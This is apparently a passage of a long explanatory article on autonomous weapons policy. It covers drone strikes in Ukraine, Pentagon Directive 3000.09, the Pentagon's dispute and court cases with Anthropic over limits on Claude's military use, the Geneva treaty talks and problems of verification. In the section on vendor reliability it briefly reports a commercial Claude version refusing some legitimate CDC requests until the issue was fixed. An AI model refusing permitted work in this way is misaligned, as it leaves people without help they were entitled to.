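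According to the Ukrainian investigators, the Molniya's makers had trained it to recognize targets with its camera. The published accounts mention no instruction to hold off when people were nearby. To spare civilians, the software would need to recognize them and have a rule for calling off the attack. The drone would also need somewhere safe to go afterward. It could crash in an empty spot in open fields, but in the middle of a city it would still be carrying a live warhead over people's homes.

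Better accuracy does not protect people if the target is civilian or dangerous to hit. An autonomous drone can be more accurate than one that flies to fixed coordinates, so it would be more likely to hit the gas station's propane and less likely to miss the station and hit a house next door.

Human pilots do not always set a high standard for machines, since some Russian drone pilots have hunted civilians. In Kherson, drone attacks killed at least 30 civilians and injured 483 between May 1 and December 16, 2024, according to city figures cited by Human Rights Watch. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. Using machines might prevent crimes that soldiers commit on impulse, but it would not stop a commander who wants to kill civilians, since the commander could choose software that attacks anyone it detects.

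Even software that does spare civilians could lead to more deaths if it made attacks cheap enough to multiply. Suppose that civilians are present in 30 of every 100 attacks, and that an unguided weapon strikes in all 30. A drone that notices the civilians and turns away 80 percent of the time would strike in only six. If the harm in each of those attacks stayed the same, then

break-even increase in attacks = 1 ÷ (1 − share of attacks called off when civilians are present)

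If each attack did 80 percent less harm, the army could make five times as many attacks before total harm returned to its old level, but with a 50 percent reduction it could make only twice as many. An army that replaces a few expensive missiles with thousands of cheap drones could easily pass that point.

The strike in Zaporizhzhia cannot settle the argument, because it was a single attack and apparently nobody had designed the drone to avoid civilians. A fair test would send drones and unguided weapons against the same mock targets, with dummies representing civilians standing, lying down and sitting in cars. Some trials would have no dummies, since a drone that always turned away would appear safe but be useless as a weapon. The test should also include a piloted drone, because being safer than an unguided weapon does not show that removing the pilot makes anyone safer.

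The number of trials matters too. If a drone turned away in all of 300 independent trials with civilians present, statisticians could say with 95 percent confidence that it would fail less than about 1 percent of the time under the same conditions. After 30 perfect trials, they could say only that it would fail less than about 10 percent of the time. These limits would not necessarily hold in smoke, in darkness or in a city that looked different from the test range.

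Armies would also have to publish combat data, including how many drones they launch, how many abort their attacks and how many crash elsewhere. A count based only on the targets the software chose would leave out the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia when the drone hit a wall on the way to its target.

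## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment and its dispute with Anthropic

Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous attacks may be only an internal instruction. The United States has had a public rule since November 2012, when Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, revised the directive in January 2023. The directive lets the military build and use weapons that attack without anyone's approval if the weapons meet certain conditions, though press reports often describe it as keeping a human in the loop.

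### What the directive requires

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even when a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may still find targets for the operator, control when the weapon fires and guide it to the target. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as by wire, so it would probably not apply to a fiber-optic drone that a pilot flies until impact.

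Commanders and operators of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation. According to the Congressional Research Service, people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. A commander who chooses an area, a time and a type of target, and who understands the weapon's limits, could meet that standard without seeing what the weapon hits.

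Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for not clearing up the ambiguity when it revised the directive. The Pentagon had reason to keep the phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centerpiece of the American position in the UN talks, where the United States has resisted a binding treaty. A flexible standard can also fit both a ship under missile attack and a drone over a village. But it gives officials no minimum to enforce. Two reviewers could disagree about whether an officer who launched a drone and chose its search area an hour earlier had exercised enough judgment.

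Other requirements are more concrete. The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an opponent who tries to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Operators need training, a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

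Most autonomous weapons also need what the directive calls senior review. Before formal development starts, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the weapon needs a second approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the official responsible for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive this procedure when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review.

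### A gun against drones and a drone that picks its target

The directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, provided they attack only objects, not people. The exemption covers weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle with people aboard, against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The 2023 revision added weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations.

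The Marine Corps' Bullfrog is a machine gun on a motorized turret, with cameras and software that find small drones, track them and aim the gun. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, told Wired in 2024 that a person had to approve firing, but that the gun could work fully autonomously if the government wanted it to. Which of the directive's rules apply to the Bullfrog therefore depends on whether the marines set it up to fire without a person's approval.

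| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance whose pilot chose the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Bullfrog that fires only when a marine approves | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Bullfrog that shoots at drones attacking a staffed base unless a marine stops it | Supervised autonomous | No |
| Bullfrog that also shoots at people unless a marine stops it | Supervised autonomous | Yes |
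| Attack drone that picks its own target | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

Some uses of the gun do not fit clearly into any of these rows. If marines on foot set up a Bullfrog beside a trench, they are not defending a vehicle or, on a strict reading, an installation. A Bullfrog on a truck may defend that truck, but the exemption does not clearly extend to the rest of the convoy. The exemption also concerns only what the gun aims at. A machine-gun bullet that misses a drone can travel more than three kilometers and kill someone, so the commander still has to consider who lives in the line of fire.

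The directive does not forbid an attack drone that picks its own target, but getting one approved would be much harder. The ten drones that a Ukrainian team reportedly launched near Bakhmut had a set search area and limited battery life, which might satisfy the rule on time and place. Legal review would be harder to pass, because the drones apparently could not spare anyone wounded or surrendering. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nobody could have done that with these drones, because they received no messages.

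A drone that attacks only one type of air defense radar would have a better chance of approval. Testers could measure how often it mistakes something else for that radar, and its commander could confine it to an area with few civilians. If the three officials approved it and it lost contact after launch, the commander's order to launch would be the last human decision.

The categories depend on what designers intend a weapon to do, which is becoming a problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The 2023 text partly addresses this by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode designed to work autonomously. But a drone's manufacturer could leave that mode out and add it later in an update.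 The Pentagon would then have to treat the update as a new weapon, even though the drone looked the same.

### A revision due in September

The Pentagon may soon replace the 2023 text. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered it to update the directive through National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. A December 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change.

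Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The administration wants to move faster. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November, he also issued guidance to buy and field counter-drone weapons faster (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). That guidance could help a gun like the Bullfrog reach troops sooner.

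Congress may intervene. A Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2026. The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave more of the content to the department. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the legislation's prospects uncertain.

### Two restrictions in a contract

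While the directive was still unchanged, the Pentagon got into a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over a stricter limit. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which American intelligence and defense agencies have used since 2024. The company let them use it for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructs the dispute from both sides' emails and filings.

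In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth required a similar clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess the military. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

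As head of research and engineering, Michael was one of the three officials who, under the directive, must approve the development of any attack drone that picks its own targets. He said the restrictions threatened the military's freedom to act. According to him, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

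Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

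Amodei refused on February 26. In his public statement he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. But he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do".

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Michael kept negotiating, and on March 4 he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

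### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. One defines such a risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California set aside the designation under that law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair procedure and had no reasonable basis for calling it a risk.

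Lin relied heavily on how little control Anthropic has over Claude once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down, and it has no technical way to enforce its two restrictions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

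The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear Anthropic's challenge under it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered that challenge. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

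On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

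Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. The CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

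On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to grant it. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Neither court had to decide whether Claude should ever control a weapon.

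### Whether a supplier may set the limit

Hegseth's case rests on democratic authority, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product.

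That worry is reasonable about future versions of Claude, but much weaker about a version already in service, because Anthropic cannot alter it. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it and can reject one that refuses too much. Tests may miss rare refusals, though, and a department that has built its systems around one model cannot replace it quickly. Michael's account of the December meeting is more troubling, because if officers really had to telephone a company during an operation, its executives would have a say in it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in military decisions beyond its two restrictions, and the phone call concerned exceptions to those restrictions.

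Declining to sell a product for one purpose is different from directing a military operation. A company that refuses to make land mines does not command the army, which can buy its mines elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the talks collapsed. The comparison would be weaker if only two or three companies made the best models and all of them refused, because those companies would then decide through their contracts what the military could do, without anyone having voted on it.

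The government's clause also has a weakness, since "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law. No American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 restricts them, but it is the Pentagon's own policy, and Trump ordered its revision a little over three months after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. A supplier that accepts the clause agrees to limits that the Pentagon can later loosen. Congress could fix this by writing limits into law, which would bind both the secretary and the companies while leaving the decision to elected officials.

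### Whether the models are reliable enough

Both sides have called Claude unpredictable, but they drew opposite conclusions. At the appeals hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He meant that Claude might not do what the government wanted, while Anthropic feared that it might do something nobody wanted, such as attack the wrong people. Anyone who thinks the first risk is serious enough to exclude a supplier should take the second seriously too.

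A language model would probably work from a data center, reading intelligence reports, choosing targets and assigning drones to them, rather than fly the drone itself. Software that picks targets on board is usually a small image-recognition program, like the one in the Russian Molniya, and Claude is far too large for such a computer. So Anthropic's restriction would not have stopped the Pentagon from building an attack drone with other software. The directive also doesn't use the term "lethal autonomous warfare". A supervised Bullfrog that shoots only at drones is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it might not count as lethal.

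Even a very good model would make mistakes at the pace of a modern air campaign. Suppose a model chose all 2,000 targets that US forces attacked in four days in Iran and was wrong once in every 1,000 choices. On average it would choose two wrong targets, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. Human staffs also make mistakes, so the useful comparison is with the mistakes they would have made with the same intelligence in the same four days.

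The court's summary of Amodei's emails contains no error rates, so outsiders cannot check his judgment. That judgment was also about the models of early 2026. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April, and his judgment may not hold for current models. The directive already describes the kind of test that would help settle the matter, with realistic conditions and an opponent who tries to deceive the system. If Claude passed such tests and outperformed experienced officers, that would greatly weaken Anthropic's argument from reliability, but not its view that a supplier may refuse.

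### The British formula

A British minister has said that a human must be in the loop but must be removable when required. This seems stricter than the American directive, which does not require a human in the loop. But a weapon whose operator can be removed must be able to select and attack targets without one, so the Pentagon would have to treat it as autonomous. It would need senior review even if a person approved every attack in peacetime exercises, unless its autonomous mode served only an exempt purpose, such as supervised defense of a base.

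The British formula could still make sense for an air defense battery that needs human approval to fire on a quiet night but fires under supervision when 50 drones arrive at once. Its crew would have to practice both ways of working, and someone would have to decide in advance what "when required" means. A minister who sets the conditions before a war at least has time to think about them. But if a lieutenant may remove the human whenever the radio link fails, the enemy could switch the machine to firing on its own by jamming the link.

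## The Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

The American directive and the British formula bind only the governments that issued them. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have been trying to agree on a common rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty is mostly a framework for separate protocols that restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each country chooses which to accept. A rule on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

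The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. After three rounds of expert meetings, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to draft the elements of an "instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

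The case for consensus is that a rule accepted by Russia, China and the United States would cover the armies most likely to use these weapons, but consensus also lets any of them hold up everyone else. Frustrated governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention, and all three powers stayed out of both.

The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria's delegate said at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

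### What the draft asks of people

The report grew out of a working draft that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch recorded on the last day of the talks the group's understanding that the September definition covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore be covered even if its crew normally approved every strike.

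The definition excludes weapons whose users have already picked a specific target or a "specific group of targets", such as a drone with terminal guidance that follows the truck its pilot marked. As an example of such a group, In den Bosch gave a particular formation that soldiers have identified. A category like "truck", from which the software picks, does not qualify. The definition would probably cover the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, because its software reportedly chose from a list of target types, though Russia could argue that people had chosen the gas station and left only the aim point to the machine.

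Ireland saw a loophole in this exclusion. Its delegate said in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that the longer a weapon operates, the less the operator's original assessment of the target can be relied on. For example, an officer might identify a column of ten military trucks and send a drone that arrives 20 minutes later, when ambulances may have joined the column. Because the officer chose the group, the drone could fall outside the definition and so avoid the limits meant for this kind of problem.

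Most of the human responsibilities in the December draft come before the attack. States should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, for instance by learning as it operates, without human intervention. States should also test the weapon in realistic simulations and train its operators. During the attack, mainly, people should be able to deactivate the weapon or it should be able to disable itself.

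None of these limits is numerical. The Red Cross pointed out during the final session that the draft set no maximum area or time. A commander who let a drone hunt for tanks across 500 square kilometers for six hours could say he had limited both.

Most of the list was still in the draft when the last session began. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep it and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Negotiators instead changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate said the old phrase could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously, whereas in practice they may exercise judgment through its design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Greece could accept the new word order because the text made clear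 that humans exercise the control.

The chair also deleted a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing. Under the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, in den Bosch explained, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the matter to future negotiations.

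### A drone that loses its link

Under the December draft, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Suppose a drone has a timer that disarms it ten minutes after launch, but it loses its radio link after one minute. For the next nine minutes, it can search and attack while nobody can stop it. It still meets the wording, because "or" allows a timer instead of a person who can deactivate the drone. At 25 meters a second, the drone could fly 13.5 kilometers in those nine minutes, so the timer would protect few people unless the drone was also confined to a set area.

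Without the timer, the answer is less clear. People could deactivate the drone when it took off but no longer can. The draft does not explicitly require this ability to last until impact, although "timely" implies that it should still exist when the drone finds a target. The ten drones launched near Bakhmut would probably fail the requirement, since they could never receive an order and nobody has described a self-destruct mechanism. An empty battery would not meet it if the drone came down with a live warhead.

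In the final week, delegates discussed a stricter wording, under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". A drone without a communications link would fail that test. Another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records Singapore's objection that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully.

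An officer may be unable to judge each incoming missile, which is a good objection to requiring constant control. It is a weaker objection to requiring the capacity to intervene, because the officer can still switch the battery off before the next wave. Jamming is a harder problem for that requirement. If every autonomous drone had to stop whenever its link failed, an enemy could defeat them all with jammers. Armies want these drones largely because links fail, so a rule strict enough to guarantee human intervention would remove much of the reason for building them.

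### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that attack people or whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and restricts all others. The July draft already prohibited using a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed such a ban, covering any weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or that has a target profile representing a person.

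The Red Cross gives three reasons. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals or terrorists could also get hold of them.

The remaining weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Unlike a tank, other objects become lawful targets only through their use or location, which can change. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but goes back to carrying passengers before the strike.

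Under these rules, an interceptor could attack a Shahed without human approval, and a drone could hunt for an air defense radar. An autonomous drone could not attack a gas station, even one fueling army trucks. The Bakhmut test would have been illegal because the drones targeted soldiers. Some lawful attacks would also require human approval. An automatic gun could not fire at infantry storming a trench at night unless someone approved, and a drone without a link to its operator could not attack a farmhouse the enemy was using as a headquarters.

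The Red Cross holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, thinks this part of its legal reasoning fails. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object. A commander can establish before launch that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that the object a drone later detects is a rocket launcher. If software chooses the target after launch, only the software can complete that check. Taken literally, the Red Cross's principle would therefore make every autonomous weapon illegal, including those the Red Cross is willing to allow.

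Sari sees three options. The weapon could hand the decision back to a person, make the legal assessment itself, or break off any attack that raised a question beyond its abilities. Handing the decision back defeats the purpose of autonomy when speed matters or the link is gone, and he doubts that current software can weigh civilian harm against military gain. Breaking off is technically the easiest option, but a drone would have to do so even when an attack on a tank threatened only an empty civilian house. The Red Cross's limits on targets would make such cases rarer, which is a practical argument for those limits even if Sari is right about the theory.

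### The argument from dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would forbid machines to kill people even if the machines made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a human being should deliberate before taking a life and bear responsibility for the death. A machine that matches a man to a profile cannot understand that he is a person or what his death means. On this view, selecting him this way wrongs him even if he is a lawful target.

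One objection is that soldiers already kill without much deliberation. A gunner who shells a trench may never know who was in it. It is also hard to see how a civilian hunted down by a drone pilot dies with more dignity than one killed by software. If autonomous weapons did spare more civilians, giving them up would mean accepting extra deaths to preserve a moment of human thought.

The argument from human dignity has to combine two conditions, that an individual is picked out to die and that no person does the picking. The first distinguishes the drone from a shell, which does not single anyone out. The second is needed because snipers also single people out, and few people think that every sniper violates human dignity. Together, the conditions cover the Bakhmut drones but exclude shells and snipers.

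Tanks are a harder case because a drone that selects a tank also kills the crew, whom nobody chose, and being inside a tank does not obviously make the decision less degrading to them. The Red Cross's proposed ban would not cover that attack. Its working paper relies mainly on the risks of unlawful killing and of the weapons spreading, which are reasons to treat a tank differently from a man on foot who might be trying to surrender.

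### Why Russia and the United States resist a treaty

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. According to Gerald Mako's article for the Lieber Institute, Russia reasons that the law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, and that the commander who assigns a mission is responsible for it. The commander can keep oversight through planning and the power to abort, without approving each attack. Russia also argues that machines do not get tired or frightened and may distinguish targets better than people can.

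The best evidence for this position is that existing law covers the worst cases. If the gas station in Zaporizhzhia had no military use, deliberately attacking it was illegal with or without a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia can also point out that it isn't alone in rejecting constant control. Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the September text does not require it, and the Red Cross itself said that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, only over its effects.

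Russia's list of ways to exercise control closely resembles the December draft. It includes limits on the types of target and on an attack's area, duration and scale, as well as realistic testing and the technical ability to intervene or deactivate the weapon. The dispute is over whether states must do these things. Under a general duty to take feasible precautions, a commander could still argue that it was reasonable to let a weapon search for targets unsupervised for six hours. A specific limit would settle more of these arguments in advance. If each state judges its own methods, Russia would also decide for itself whether it had enough control over the drones it sent to Zaporizhzhia.

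The United States objects more to the wording. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it argued in 2025 that "human control" is a new term that the law of armed conflict does not require and that governments interpret differently. It preferred to spell out existing duties and measures that help armies meet them. The objection has some merit, since delegates who had discussed the subject for a decade were still arguing over the order of "human", "judgment" and "control". But the phrase in the Pentagon's own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise.

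The United States also favored voluntary norms over a treaty. Governments can agree on such norms sooner, and can revise them as the technology changes without asking parliaments to ratify each revision. They can also abandon them more easily, and are most likely to do so during a war.

Britain, France and Germany were willing to work out the rules before deciding whether they would be legally binding. In September France's delegate described the draft as elements that could later make up an instrument, and Britain wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support". This approach lets a skeptical government help write a rule without first promising to be bound by it, but the same government can weaken the text for two years and then refuse to make it binding.

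### What states decided in November

The convention's review conference ended early on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the mandate, Jurist reported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. They will decide whether it is binding once it is drafted.

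Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which asked only for the elements of an instrument. But the group still works by consensus, so in 2028 any party could block a binding text again. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the disagreements left from the first.

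Campaigners often cite the number of states on their side, but these counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. By the middle of the November conference, its count had reached 98. The coalition titled its announcement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, and a government that is open to negotiating may still reject the result.

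The larger figure of 163 states must include some outside the convention, which has only 128 parties. It is in the range of votes in the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members and can adopt resolutions without consensus. In December 2024, for instance, 166 states voted there for a resolution that called for consultations on autonomous weapons. Support for such a resolution may mean support for little more than further talks. In Geneva, one party can block a proposal even if the other 127 support it.

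### What the public thinks

Public opinion is less hostile to military AI in general than the campaign's name might suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a survey of 9,000 people that the polling company Ipsos carried out online in January 2026, with 1,000 people each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

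Respondents rated six uses of AI on a seven-point scale, from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three did not directly involve lethal force: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

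The fully autonomous system received the least support in all nine countries. Support was consistently higher for nonlethal uses and fell as the machine did more by itself. The researchers also measured principled opposition with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed with these statements were less supportive of the fully autonomous system, but agreement was not broadly associated with support across all six uses. The strongest predictor of overall support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it.

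The survey doesn't measure support for a treaty, since nobody was asked about one. Each combination of lethality and autonomy had only one example, so the wording of that example may have influenced the ratings. "Enemy units" could mean tanks or people, and calling the weapon a defense system may have made it more acceptable. A question about a drone that hunts individual soldiers might have drawn more opposition. The sample also left out Ukraine and Russia, whose people live with these weapons.

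### Whether anyone could check

Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for a person's approval. An army could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other one after they leave. The December draft does not address this problem. States would conduct their own legal reviews and investigate their own incidents, and any exchange of practices would be voluntary. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

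If an army installs a banned program only before a mission, inspectors could check every drone in the depot and find nothing. Random inspections would work well if software stayed the same. If one drone in 100 carried the program, checking 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95.

Defining autonomous weapons by capability helps a little, because inspectors would not have to prove which mode a drone had used. But if "capable" includes whatever an update could add, the definition could cover almost any armed drone with a camera and an adequate computer. If it covers only software already installed, an army can avoid it by waiting to install the software that makes the drone autonomous.

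In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. For each attack, the army would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would give an international body only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. To protect military secrets, the army would open the record only if someone later disputed the strike. The body would then check it against the code. An army could still forge a record at the time of the attack or refuse to open it, though a refusal would arouse suspicion.

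Investigators can also learn from wreckage, without the attacker's cooperation, that a drone had no antenna or cable and so could not have received an order to stop. A treaty could therefore require every autonomous weapon to carry a working receiver, which is easier to check than whether anyone used it. Software could still ignore the signal, and jamming would make the receiver useless, but the rule would prohibit drones like the reported Molniya that nobody could have recalled even in perfect conditions.

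The Red Cross's proposal, which would ban autonomous attacks against people, is harder for armies to accept than the September text, but it would be easier to enforce because violations would be easier to prove. If a drone with no means of communication kills a soldier in an empty field, the wreck and its location are strong evidence that the attack broke the ban. Under the September text, investigators would have to establish whether a distant commander exercised adequate "control and human judgment", which they could not determine from the wreck.

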